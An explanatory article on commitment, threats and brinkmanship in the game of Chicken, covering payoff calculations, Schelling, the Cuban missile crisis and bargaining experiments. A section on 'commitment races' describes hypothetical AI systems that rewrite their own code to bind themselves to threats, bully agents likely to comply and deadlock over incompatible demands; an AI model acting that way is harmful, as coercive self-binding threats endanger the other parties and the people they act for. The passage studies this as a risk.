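# Commitment and extortion between AI agents in games of Chicken

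## What is the game of Chicken, and what counts as a commitment or a threat?

Chicken is a game for two players in which each does best by standing firm while the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way. It is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other. A driver who swerves loses face, and if neither swerves they crash. Game theorists use the contest to model standoffs ranging from disputes over right of way to confrontations between nuclear powers. Biologists call the same structure the hawk–dove game, in which two animals contesting a territory can each fight or back off. It can also arise between AI agents that act for different people or firms. A player can gain by visibly losing the ability to give way, and a computer program may be able to do that in ways that a person cannot.

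### The payoffs and the equilibria

Suppose two drivers, A and B, choose at the same moment whether to swerve or go straight. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The numbers are utilities, which measure how strongly each driver prefers one result to another and account for the driver's attitude to risk. With a crash at −10 and a tie at 0, a driver considers giving way for certain (−1) exactly as bad as a gamble with a 10% chance of a crash and a 90% chance of a tie.

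A player's best response is the choice with the highest payoff given what the other player does. If B swerves, A gets 1 by going straight and 0 by swerving, so A should go straight. If B goes straight, A gets −1 by swerving and −10 by going straight, so A should swerve. The same holds for B, so each driver's best response is the opposite of what the other does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player would gain by changing alone. The two cells in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves are Nash equilibria. Both swerving is not an equilibrium, because either driver could get 1 instead of 0 by going straight. The crash is not one either, because either driver could get −1 instead of −10 by swerving.

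There is one more equilibrium, in which both drivers leave the choice to chance. Let q be the probability that B goes straight. A's expected payoff, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, is then:

- from swerving: (1 − q) × 0 + q × (−1) = −q
- from going straight: (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−10) = 1 − 11q

A is willing to randomise only if the two expected payoffs are equal, and −q = 1 − 11q gives q = 1/10. The same calculation for B gives the same probability for A. Each driver therefore goes straight one time in ten, and since they choose independently, they crash 1% of the time. Both swerve 81% of the time, and only one swerves in the remaining 18%. Each driver's expected payoff is −q, or −0.1, which comes entirely from the crashes because the wins and losses cancel out.

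For any game of Chicken, write W for the payoff from winning, T for a tie, L for giving way and C for a crash, with W > T > L > C. The same steps give

q = (W − T) / [(W − T) + (L − C)]

Here W − T is what a driver gains by going straight against someone who swerves, and L − C is what a driver loses by going straight against someone who does the same. In the running example that is 1/(1 + 9). If only the crash changes, the formula shrinks to one divided by the size of the crash:

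| Payoff from a crash | Each goes straight | They crash | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 20% | 4% | −0.2 |
| −10 | 10% | 1% | −0.1 |
| −100 | 1% | 0.01% | −0.01 |
| −1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | −0.001 |

When a crash is worse, drivers in this equilibrium crash so much less often that their average loss from crashes falls. But this result assumes that the drivers know each other's payoffs and adjust to them exactly. If each driver went straight by mistake 1% of the time whatever the stakes, and a crash had a payoff of −1,000, each would lose 0.1 on average from crashes, a hundred times the figure in the table.

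Chicken is easy to confuse with the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Chicken A's best choice depends on what A expects B to do, which gives B a reason to influence that expectation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, the counterpart of going straight, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. A player who announces in advance that he will defect doesn't change the other's best reply, which was already to defect. The running example would become a Prisoner's Dilemma if a crash were less bad than giving way, with a payoff of, say, −0.5.

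### Commitments

The payoffs don't determine which of the two drivers should give way, but custom sometimes does. In most animal contests over territory, the owner fights and the intruder leaves, although the reverse convention would be just as stable and one kind of spider follows it. The drivers could also let a coin flip that they both see decide. Neither would gain by disobeying it, and each would expect 0 on average, which is better than −0.1. Customs and coin flips both depend on something the drivers share, whereas a driver can make a commitment alone.

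A commitment is a step that removes or penalises some of an agent's own later options, so that it will act in a fixed way. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) illustrated this in *An Essay on Bargaining* with the sale of a house. A buyer would pay up to $20,000, and the seller knows it. If the buyer merely insists on $16,000, the seller can wait, since the buyer would rather pay more than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this, and has to take $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer deceives nobody when he says he will not go above $16,000, because he has arranged to be worse off if he does.

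In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) counted several manoeuvres as commitments. An agent may remove the option of backing down, as a driver does by going too fast to stop. It may pass the decision to someone who will want to carry it out, such as an insurance company with a claim to pursue. Or it may keep the option but attach a penalty to it, as a person does by arranging to look like a coward in public if he retreats. In the running example, a fine on swerving would have to exceed 9, the difference in payoff between giving way and crashing, to work as a commitment. Schelling regarded the power to commit oneself in such games as equivalent to having the first move. He added that moving first does not by itself win the game, because the outcome still depends on the second player, whose expectations the commitment has changed.

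### Threats, warnings and promises

A plain commitment fixes what an agent will do, while a threat fixes how it will respond to the other side. A threat is a declared plan to harm the other side if it does not comply, where carrying out the plan would also hurt the agent itself. Schelling reserved the word for acts that the threatener would plainly prefer not to carry out if the occasion arose, and proposed "warning" for the rest. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. If he says that he will shoot, he is making a threat. A warning gives the other side true information about someone's incentives, and it can help both sides avoid an outcome that neither wants.

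It matters that a threat is conditional. Schelling imagined someone who threatens to blow up both himself and his companion unless the companion closes the window. Committing unconditionally to the explosion would be useless, since the companion would then have no reason to close the window. In Chicken, the difference between a threat and an unconditional commitment almost disappears. A driver who would go straight if the other goes straight would also go straight if the other swerves, because that gives him a payoff of 1. Both therefore amount to a plan to go straight whatever the other driver does.

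Schelling argued that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had taken roughly the opposite view. In an example from the 1956 essay, a driver threatens to smash an old car with a new one. The owner of the old car will make way if he believes the threat and would rather make way than be in a collision. The new car's value influences his choice only by affecting whether he believes the threat. It also affects how much the threatener loses if something goes wrong.

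A promise is a commitment to the other party, who can hold the promiser to it or release him. Schelling noted that a company benefits from its legal "right" to be sued, because few people would lend it money otherwise. A kidnapper may want to free his prisoner, and the prisoner may be willing to keep quiet afterwards, but the release may not happen because the prisoner cannot make his promise of silence binding. Threats usually depend on promises as well. A government cannot bring spies out of hiding merely by threatening relentless pursuit; it must also promise immunity to those who come forward. Extortion, the use of a threat to take something the other side would not otherwise give, also requires a promise, since the victim has no reason to comply if the harm will follow anyway.

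### Why a threat needs a commitment behind it

A threat or promise is credible when the other side believes it because the agent will actually carry it out. The other side may believe a bluff, but a bluff is not credible in this sense. We can see why most threats that would hurt the agent to carry out are not credible by changing the running example so that B chooses first and A sees B's choice before acting. Beforehand, A tells B, "If you go straight, so will I."

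```
B chooses first
|
|-- B swerves, then A chooses
|     |-- A swerves         A gets 0,    B gets 0
|     |-- A goes straight   A gets 1,    B gets -1
|
|-- B goes straight, then A chooses
      |-- A swerves         A gets -1,   B gets 1
      |-- A goes straight   A gets -10,  B gets -10
```

Game theorists solve such a tree by backward induction, which means starting with the last decision. If B has swerved, A goes straight and gets 1 rather than 0. If B has gone straight, A swerves and gets −1 rather than crashing for −10. B can foresee both replies, so B expects −1 from swerving and 1 from going straight, and goes straight. A's announcement makes no difference because A would have no reason to carry it out once B had gone straight.

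Nash equilibrium does not rule out the empty threat. Suppose A plans to go straight whatever happens, and B plans to swerve. B's plan is the best response to A's, and A gets 1, the highest payoff in the game. Neither would gain by changing plans, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium, but only because B never tests the threat. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard. A subgame is, roughly, what remains of a game from some point onward, and a subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never expect to reach. A's plan fails this standard in the subgame that begins after B goes straight, because A would then do better to swerve. The only subgame perfect equilibrium is the one found by backward induction, in which B goes straight and A swerves in reply.

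If A gives up the ability to swerve before B chooses, and B sees this, only two of the four outcomes remain. B can swerve for −1 or crash for −10, so B swerves. A's announcement has the same wording as before, but A no longer has the better option of swerving if B goes straight. The announcement is now a warning in Schelling's sense, because A is telling B what A is already bound to do.

People do not always reason backwards like this. In laboratory games, some subjects pass up money that a self-interested player would take, and others do not count on their opponent to be self-interested. A threat without commitment can work on such people, but only because they are unsure what the threatener will do.

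### Where the game and the steering wheel come from

The idea of winning by binding oneself did not begin with Chicken. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling later recalled that he hit on it in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding treatise of game theory. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations and kept seeing it in practice. In his 1956 essay, a driver speeds up so that he cannot stop, which forces the other driver to yield. His 1960 book has an example closer to the missing steering wheel, in which strikers sit down on a railway line. Schelling suggested that the engineer set the train to a slow speed and conspicuously climb down from the cab. The strikers could counter this by locking themselves to the rails and throwing away the key, provided that they could tell the engineer before he left the controls.

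Chicken became a metaphor for nuclear strategy in 1959, when the philosopher Bertrand Russell, in *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, compared it to the "brinkmanship" of US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles. Russell described two fast cars on a long straight road, each with its wheels on the white line, and said the game was played by "youthful degenerates". He was criticizing the governments of both East and West, and did not advise them on how to win.

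Writers on the game usually credit the image of a driver throwing the steering wheel out of the window to the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his book *On Escalation* (1965). *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010) collects extracts from his work, including a description of escalation as a "competition in risk-taking", which a reviewer in The New York Review of Books likened to the adolescent game. Kahn also used the phrase "rationality of irrationality" for tactics in which a party gains by acting irrationally or by being expected to. Throwing away the wheel fits this description because it is a calculated act that leaves the driver unable to turn away from an oncoming car, and given these payoffs, neither driver would drive on into one if they could still steer.

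## Why does throwing away the steering wheel win, and when does it fail?

Suppose A throws the steering wheel out of the window while B is watching from some distance away. B's best reply is then to swerve, which gives A 1 instead of the −0.1 that each driver expects in the mixed equilibrium, where both choose at random. A therefore gains 1.1 and B loses 0.9. A gains more than B loses because the commitment removes the 1% chance of a crash.

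Throwing away the steering wheel helps A because B then knows A's choice and can only respond to it. A driver alone on the road could only lose by doing this. Although the cars may still reach the point of collision at the same instant, A is the first mover because A committed to a course while B could still choose one.

How much A gains by throwing away the steering wheel depends on what would have happened otherwise. If custom already required B to give way, A would have got 1 anyway, so A gives up the ability to steer and gains nothing. If custom required A to give way, the commitment raises A's payoff from −1 to 1.

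### What a commitment needs in order to work

Throwing away the steering wheel wins only if A cannot undo the commitment. B must also see it in time, understand it, still be able to swerve, and prefer swerving to crashing.

Contracts are often easier to undo than they look. In the house sale described earlier, the buyer bets $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000. Schelling pointed out that the seller could offer the person who took the bet a modest sum to release the buyer. If that person refused, the seller could sell the house for $16,000, and that person would win nothing. The bet moves the bargaining to a third party but doesn't end it. A buyer who made similar bets with many people would be safer, since the seller would have to find and pay all of them.

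Commitment can go wrong when news of it travels slowly. Schelling imagined people who bargain by letter and treat a certain oath as unbreakable. A sworn offer binds its writer once signed, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives and may already have signed a conflicting offer. Someone known to be unreachable then has an advantage, because the other side can't deter them by writing. Similarly, B could defeat A's tactic by putting on a blindfold, as long as A noticed before throwing away the wheel.

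B must also understand that the object A threw out was the steering wheel, and that A can no longer swerve. In one of Schelling's examples, a gunman with six bullets holds up twenty men. They could overwhelm him if they accepted six deaths, and a firm threat to do so might make him surrender, but not if he doesn't understand their language.

If B has already thrown away its steering wheel, A loses 10 by throwing away its own, instead of 1 by swerving. Some first moves prevent the other side from making the same move. Schelling suggested, not quite seriously, that the right of way might belong to the first driver to become fully and visibly insured against every consequence of an accident. That driver has no reason to avoid a collision, so no company will insure the other driver.

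A has least control over whether B responds to incentives. B may be drunk, furious or asleep, or may care more about not being bullied than A assumed. If B would rather crash than give way, B's payoffs differ from those in the table, and throwing away the wheel won't make B swerve.

### How often can it fail before it stops being worthwhile?

All these failures can go into one number. Let q be the probability that B goes straight even though A has committed. A then expects

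(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−10) = 1 − 11q

This beats the −0.1 of the mixed equilibrium only if q is below 10%. At 5% A expects 0.45, and at 20% A expects −1.2, which is worse than giving way. If the alternative is a tie or a fair coin flip, each worth 0, the break-even point drops to 1/11, or about 9%.

The 10% figure matches how often B goes straight in the mixed equilibrium because throwing away the steering wheel doesn't change what A earns by going straight against a given B. The commitment helps A only by making B less likely to go straight than before. If B doesn't notice it, B still goes straight 10% of the time, and A's expected payoff stays at −0.1.

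The worse the crash, the less often the tactic can fail before it stops being worthwhile. The break-even failure rate falls to 1% with a crash at −100, and to 0.1% at −1,000. A worse crash also gives B a stronger reason to swerve, so B's stubbornness should cause fewer failures. But it doesn't prevent failures caused by fog or bad brakes, so the tactic becomes more dangerous where those are the risk.

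### What if the other driver might have misread the signal?

Economists usually study first moves with a model of two firms deciding how much to produce. If one firm commits to a large output, the other does best to produce less, and the first firm profits. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight chance of the second firm misperceiving the first one's choice eliminates the first mover's advantage.

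His argument concerns pure strategies, in which each player picks one action with certainty. In a pure equilibrium, the follower already knows what the leader will do, so it attributes any signal of a different action to error and ignores it. Since the leader can't change the follower's reply, it should choose its best action against that reply. So however small the chance of error, the only pure equilibria are those of the game in which both players choose at once. The firms' game has just one, and it is worse for the leader.

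Chicken has two pure-strategy equilibria, so noisy observation has a milder effect there than in games with only one. The equilibrium in which A wins survives, but so does the one in which B wins. Suppose both drivers are certain that A will swerve. If A throws out the wheel anyway, B assumes the observation was mistaken and drives on. A foresees this and keeps the wheel. Perfect observation would rule this out, because B would know that A could not turn and would swerve.

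B has to be very sure that A will swerve for this to happen. When A's course is already fixed, B should swerve if the chance that A is going straight exceeds 10%. If the signal is wrong 1% of the time, then by Bayes' rule, the rule for updating beliefs on new evidence, B should swerve after seeing the wheel fly out unless B had previously put the chance of A going straight below 1 in 892. If the signal is wrong 10% of the time, the threshold is 1 in 82.

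Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied to Bagwell in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showing that his conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. His game always has a mixed equilibrium that comes close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, calculated this equilibrium for a version with 1% noise. The leader commits 99% of the time, and a follower who sees the commitment always gives way. Because the leader occasionally does not commit, the follower has a reason to pay attention to the signal.

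Huck and Müller then ran the game with 120 economics students in Berlin. If the leader committed and the follower gave way, the leader earned 4.80 German marks and the follower 2.40. If the follower refused, they earned 1.60 and 0.80. The ordinary outcome without commitment paid them 3.20 and 4.80. The students played in three groups of twenty pairs, each group with a different level of noise, and changed partners in each of the five rounds. Eleven more pairs later played ten rounds at the highest noise level.

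| Chance of a wrong signal | Leaders committing in the first round | Leaders committing in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Noise discouraged beginners, but experienced leaders kept their advantage. Followers mostly believed the signal, refusing only 16 of the 212 times they saw a commitment in the noisy games. The result should carry over to Chicken fairly well. Once the follower had given way, leaders in the experiment would have earned more if they had not committed, but a driver in Chicken would not.

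Followers who could see the leader's move perfectly still refused in 10.4% of cases. Some gave up 1.60 marks to punish the leader for committing, and one did so in four consecutive rounds. In the running example, that refusal rate would leave A slightly worse off than in the mixed equilibrium, although people would presumably refuse less often if refusing meant a crash.

Theorists still disagree about how robust commitment is. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, proved that, except for special payoffs, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the noiseless game approximately survives small noise, with any number of players. But Schlag and Oechssler (2000), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, modelled learning and evolution in Bagwell's example and found that almost every such process can end with no advantage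 for the leader. Many can only end that way, which doesn't fit well with how the Berlin students played.

If looking at the leader's move lowers the follower's payoff even slightly, this may undermine commitment as much as noise does. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, showed that in many standard games it leaves both players with the payoffs they would get if the follower could not see the leader. A follower who is sure what the leader will do has no reason to accept the loss from looking, and a leader whom nobody watches gains nothing by committing. But if followers can choose how precise a signal to buy, as in the contests that Pelosse (2024) analysed in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, there is a mixed equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment. In any case, a driver who wants to win should make the missing wheel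 obvious, at no loss to the other driver.

### Threats that leave something to chance

Once A has thrown away the wheel, A loses 10 if B doesn't yield, whether B is acting out of spite, has failed brakes or never saw the signal. Schelling's remedy was to make the threat smaller, which A can do by threatening a chance of a crash instead of a certain one, since A can't make the crash itself less bad.

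Suppose A installs a device that reacts to B. If B swerves, the device keeps A going straight. If B goes straight, it crashes the cars with probability r and otherwise makes A swerve. B gets −1 by swerving. By refusing, B gets 1 with probability 1 − r and −10 with probability r, which averages 1 − 11r. B does better to swerve if

1 − 11r < −1, which means r > 2/11, or about 18%

In the general notation, the threshold is (W − L)/(W − C), B's gain from getting away with a refusal divided by the difference between B's best and worst payoffs. A therefore needs less than a fifth of the full threat.

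If B refuses anyway, A either swerves and gets −1 or crashes and gets −10. At r = 20%, A's average payoff is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−10) = −2.8, compared with −10 under full commitment. The last column of the table gives the refusal rate at which A does no better than it would in the mixed equilibrium.

| Chance of a crash if B refuses | B expects from refusing | A expects if B refuses | A breaks even at a refusal rate of |
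|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.1 | −1.9 | B always refuses |
| 20% | −1.2 | −2.8 | 29% |
| 50% | −4.5 | −5.5 | 17% |
| 100% | −10 | −10 | 10% |

The device has to respond to what B does. If A committed to going straight 20% of the time whatever B did, B would still swerve, but A would win only 20% of the time.

Schelling's second reason for keeping threats small is that threats can go off by accident. A robber's gun may fire before the victim can comply. Suppose the device has an r/10 chance of crashing the cars even when B swerves. At r = 100%, the risk of a crash is then 10% and A's expected payoff is −0.1, which eliminates the whole gain from the threat. At r = 20%, the risk is 2% and A's expected payoff is 0.78.

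However, A should not lower the risk all the way to 18%. At r = 20%, refusing leaves B only 0.2 worse off on average, compared with 9 under full commitment. A B who mistakenly puts the 20% risk at 15% will refuse. Schelling's case for the smallest effective threat assumes that refusals have causes unrelated to the threat's size, such as a message that never arrived. He accepted that if opponents differ in how much they fear the punishment, a larger threat will deter more of them.

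The threshold of 2/11 also applies when B is unsure whether A has really thrown away the steering wheel. Suppose B thinks there is a 20% chance that the wheel is gone, and expects A to swerve otherwise. B then faces the same gamble as with the device, and should swerve. A commitment can therefore win even if B thinks it is probably fake. But if the wheel is gone and B refuses to swerve, A gets −10, rather than the expected −2.8 with the device.

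### Brinkmanship

A cannot get the same effect by announcing, "If you go straight, I may crash into you," because A would still be free to swerve. Whether they crash has to depend on chance. Schelling's ideal device was a roulette wheel in a box that spins once a day and starts a total war if a certain number comes up. Its owner shows the other side that it will keep running until they comply, and that nobody can stop it before then. Similarly, suppose someone in a rowing boat wants a companion to row. Threatening to drown them both is unconvincing, but rocking the boat creates an immediate risk that the companion can end by picking up the oars.

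Schelling called this brinkmanship, which means deliberately creating a risk of war that neither side fully controls. He compared the brink to a slope that gets steeper further down, where a person may slip however hard they try not to, rather than a cliff edge where they could stand safely and decide whether to jump. Such a threat stays credible even after the other side has defied it without disaster, because surviving the risk once does not make it any smaller the next time.

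The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the usual example of brinkmanship, which Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) describe in *We haven't got but one more day* as "a deliberate and controlled loss of control". Their history of the crisis illustrates how hard that control is. After American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, President Kennedy's advisers considered an air strike but voted 11 to 6 to start with a naval blockade. The blockade set no deadline, and the navy enforced it gently, letting one tanker through without boarding it. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev seems to have taken this as encouragement. On 26 October he offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, and a day later he also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey.

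Meanwhile both leaders were losing control of events. On the Saturday an anti-aircraft missile brought down an American plane over Cuba. The Soviet leadership had twice drafted and then cancelled orders allowing its commander on the island to use tactical nuclear weapons against an invasion. Dixit and colleagues model the crisis as a game of Chicken played in real time, in which both sides bear a continuing risk until one gives way. They estimate that the risks were "frighteningly high", and they reject the simpler account that an American threat forced the Soviets to retreat. The Soviet leadership had decided on the Monday, before Kennedy announced the blockade, not to let the crisis lead to war. The Americans did not know this, and by Saturday they were planning an air strike for early the following week.

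## What happens when both agents can commit?

Suppose both drivers can throw away the steering wheel, and each must decide whether to do so without seeing the other's choice. If both commit, they crash and get −10 each. If only one commits, the other sees it and swerves. If neither does, they play the ordinary game, which is worth −0.1 to each in the mixed equilibrium.

| | B does not commit | B commits |
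|---|---|---|
| **A does not commit** | −0.1, −0.1 | −1, 1 |
| **A commits** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Deciding whether to commit is therefore another game of Chicken, with almost the same payoffs as the original. If B is going to commit, A should not, and if B is not, A should. There are two equilibria in which one driver commits and the other gives way, and one in which both leave the decision to chance. Let p be the probability that B commits. A then expects:

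- from committing: (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−10) = 1 − 11p
- from not committing: (1 − p) × (−0.1) + p × (−1) = −0.1 − 0.9p

Committing and not committing have the same expected payoff when each driver commits with probability p = 1.1/10.1, or about 10.9%. Both drivers then commit in 1.2% of games, and all of those end in a crash. Neither commits in 79% of games, and 1% of those end in a crash, which adds 0.8 percentage points. The total risk of a crash rises from 1% to about 2%, and each driver's expected payoff falls from −0.1 to about −0.2.

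More chances to commit make this worse. Suppose there are several moments before the cars meet at which either driver can throw out the wheel, and each driver sees what happened at one moment before the next arrives. If both randomise every time, working backwards from the last chance gives these results:

| Chances to commit before the game | Total risk of a crash | Each expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | −0.10 |
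| 1 | 2.0% | −0.20 |
| 2 | 2.9% | −0.29 |
| 5 | 5.4% | −0.54 |
| 10 | 8.0% | −0.80 |
| 20 | 9.7% | −0.97 |

As the number of chances to commit grows, each driver's expected payoff falls towards −1, the payoff for giving way at the start. A driver who holds back now still has to get through all the later chances, so holding back is worth less and the drivers are more likely to commit. With many chances ahead, each driver commits at the first one about 18% of the time.

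### Why a power that helps one agent can hurt both

If only A can commit, A gets 1 and B gets −1. If both can, and they randomise, each gets −0.2. Suppose the drivers choose beforehand whether to fit their cars with a removable steering wheel:

| | B has a fixed wheel | B has a removable wheel |
|---|---|---|
| **A has a fixed wheel** | −0.1, −0.1 | −1, 1 |
| **A has a removable wheel** | 1, −1 | −0.2, −0.2 |

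Each driver is better off with a removable wheel, whatever the other does. Deciding whether to acquire the power to commit is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma, although deciding whether to use it is a game of Chicken. A ban on removable wheels for both drivers would benefit them both. But if only A gave up its removable wheel, B would commit and A would get −1.

This assumes that nothing settles in advance which driver commits. If custom gives that role to A, B does not commit, and the only effect of the ability to commit is that A wins.

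Two-sided commitment can also cause losses without any collision. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) gives an example in which an adviser knows the facts and a decision-maker does not. Each can promise to destroy some of their own money if the decision-maker takes a certain action when the facts are against it. Without such promises, their payoffs always add up to 6. If both make promises at the same time, there is an equilibrium in which the total falls to 5, because the adviser loses 2 and the decision-maker gains only 1. No money is destroyed in this equilibrium. The adviser cannot avoid the loss by withdrawing its own promise, because the decision-maker's promise would remain and leave the adviser with nothing.

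### The race to commit before learning

AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described the general problem in a 2019 post, *The Commitment Races problem*, about agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. He called such agents both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who is likely to comply without retaliating, and comply with credible threats themselves unless they are worried enough about their reputation. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control the other, so each wants to commit as soon as possible.

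Committing "first" here means committing before learning of the other agent's commitment, regardless of clock time. If A throws out the wheel at noon and B does the same at five past without having heard, both are committed and they crash. But if B works out at eleven o'clock that A is certain to throw out the wheel at noon, B will plan to swerve, and A has won an hour before doing anything. B would have done better not to think about A at all, or to commit before doing so.

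An agent that wants to commit before learning about others also has to commit before it has finished thinking. Kokotajlo compared this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns and a pot of money grows until one of them takes it. Both gain if they let it grow, but each wants to take it just before the other does. Similarly, agents would all benefit from thinking longer before they commit, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest. He imagined two AI systems that rewrite themselves early on to punish anyone who bullies them, but with slightly different definitions of a fair demand. When they meet years later, each one's commitment requires it to treat the other as a bully.

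Kokotajlo argued that the pressure to commit early acts on agents while they are still immature, so they may bind themselves before they are wise enough to foresee this problem and choose a better commitment. He had once resolved to be an updateless agent, one that sticks to the policy that looked best before it received its information. He was later glad that he had no way to make the resolution binding.

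Devastating threats and destructive fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo gave several reasons why they might be more common among AI systems. People can rarely make a lifelong commitment at will, but an AI system may be able to make one by changing its code. Others may also find its commitments easier to believe. Some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against, which makes threatening safer for them. Reputation may restrain them less, either because a single threat could be so damaging or because they don't expect to meet other powerful agents that would exploit a show of weakness. He added that people do make brutal threats where there is no authority to stop them, so it would not be good enough for AI systems to behave only as well as people have.

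These arguments are about what could happen, and Kokotajlo said he wasn't certain the problem was a big one. Credibility can also prevent a crash, because B will swerve if it can check A's commitment the moment A makes it. The danger comes from agents that can commit faster than others can detect the commitment.

### Two demands for 60 per cent

Suppose two AI systems are negotiating over a resource. Each can build a successor that will demand 60% of it and accept nothing less, but the other needs an hour to verify what the successor is bound to do. If A locks in its demand and B verifies this while still uncommitted, B settles for 40%. If both lock in their demands within the same hour, neither can verify the other's commitment before making its own, and the successors can't reach a deal because their demands total 120%.

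If each agent chose when to commit at random over a day, the chance of an overlap would be about 8%. But each wants to commit first, so both will tend to commit as early as they can, which makes an overlap much more likely.

Whether incompatible demands end in deadlock depends on what it costs to back down. Economists have studied this since the 1980s in models where two people divide a pie. In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996), both sides state a demand and can later retreat from it at a cost. The cost grows with the size of the retreat, and each side knows both costs from the start. In the model's only equilibrium, the two sides agree, and a side gets a larger share if its own cost of retreating is higher.

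Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, reached a similar result with a simpler second stage, in which each side either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer. Suppose each side loses another 1% of the pie as a penalty for every 1% it concedes. Each side's share in equilibrium is then between a third and two thirds. If A's penalty triples, A's share is between 60% and 80%. The model discourages excessive demands because the more one side demands, the more the other loses by giving in, which strengthens the other's commitment.

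Deadlock appears when the negotiators don't know in advance whether they will be able to back down. The economist Vincent Crawford made this assumption in 1982, when he turned Schelling's ideas about commitment into a formal model. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) analysed a version in which both sides announce demands and then each privately learns its own cost of backing down. With probability q, that cost is more than the total amount being divided, so that side won't back down. Otherwise backing down is free. For any q between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the two sides deadlock with probability q². If q is below one half, every equilibrium has some risk of deadlock.

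To see why an even split breaks down, let q be 20% and suppose that B asks for half. If A asks for 65%, a side that is free to retreat does best to do so, because the other may be stuck. (If both retreat, they split the difference.)

| | Probability | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| Both are stuck | 4% | 0 |
| Only A is stuck | 16% | 65% |
| Only B is stuck | 16% | 50% |
| Neither is stuck | 64% | 57.5% |

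A gets 55.2% on average, more than the 50% it would have got by asking for half. B has the same incentive. Each agent hopes to be the only one that cannot back down, but occasionally both agents are unable to back down.

Dutta then varied what the two sides know. If they learn each other's costs before deciding whether to retreat, deadlock remains possible as long as those costs are either zero or prohibitive. It disappears if both sides face the same cost, which could be anything from zero to more than the value of the pie, and each observes it with a slight error. An excessive demand then tends to backfire, as in the models where the costs are known from the start. An agent that can only be completely free or bound is therefore more likely to end up in deadlock than one whose cost of retreating can fall in between, and changing an agent's code may well produce the all-or-nothing kind.

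The most pessimistic results come from models in which commitments cost little and can't be revoked. In *Disagreement and Authority*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007; revised version published 2008) let each negotiator either stay flexible or pay a small cost to commit to a demand. In equilibrium, either one side takes the whole pie or the two sides probably end up with nothing. Pei (2025) restates the reasoning in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*. If two flexible negotiators would split the pie equally, nobody should pay to commit to half or less, so anyone who commits will demand more than half. A flexible opponent will accept whatever is left, while a committed opponent will also demand more than half, making agreement impossible. Demanding 60% is therefore no safer than demanding everything, so nobody does it.

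Suppose a negotiator loses 1% of the pie by committing. If the other side commits with probability p, a negotiator who commits to demanding the whole pie gets (1 − p) − 0.01 on average, and one who stays flexible gets (1 − p)/2. The two are equal when p is 98%. If each side commits at that rate, both commit at once 96% of the time, and each is left with 1% of the pie on average. The drivers in the running example committed only 10.9% of the time because they had much to lose from a crash, whereas a negotiator whose opponent demands everything gets nothing by yielding and loses only 1% of the pie by clashing.

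Conflict can become harder to avoid when commitments sometimes fail. Say each attempt to commit works 90% of the time, and B always tries. If A stays flexible, A gets half the pie in the 10% of cases where B's attempt fails, for an average of 5% of the pie. If A also tries, A gets the whole pie in the 9% of cases where only A succeeds and half in the 1% where both fail, for an average of 8.5% after subtracting the cost of trying. So A tries too, and one side yielding to the other is no longer an equilibrium. Both attempts succeed 81% of the time, and the two agents end up in conflict.

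Later models relax these assumptions. In Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), *Tough negotiations*, commitments wear off at random, which leads to a war of attrition that delays agreement. For more than two parties, *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* found that a wasteful equilibrium always exists when agreement has to be unanimous, but never under majority rule, presumably because the majority can leave out a member who demands too much. Pei showed that if each settlement becomes the starting point for the next negotiation, patient negotiators can sustain an equilibrium in which they nearly always commit to an equal split.

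Laboratory subjects did better than the theory predicted. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of subjects divide 12 euros. One player proposed a division, and if they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. In one version, both could first bind themselves to a minimum share. In theory, a self-interested responder should hold out for 10 euros, and the proposer should not commit. But the subjects in both roles mostly committed to an equal split, and in the late rounds almost none of the money was lost. Without commitments, responders were still rejecting low offers and losing money in the late rounds.

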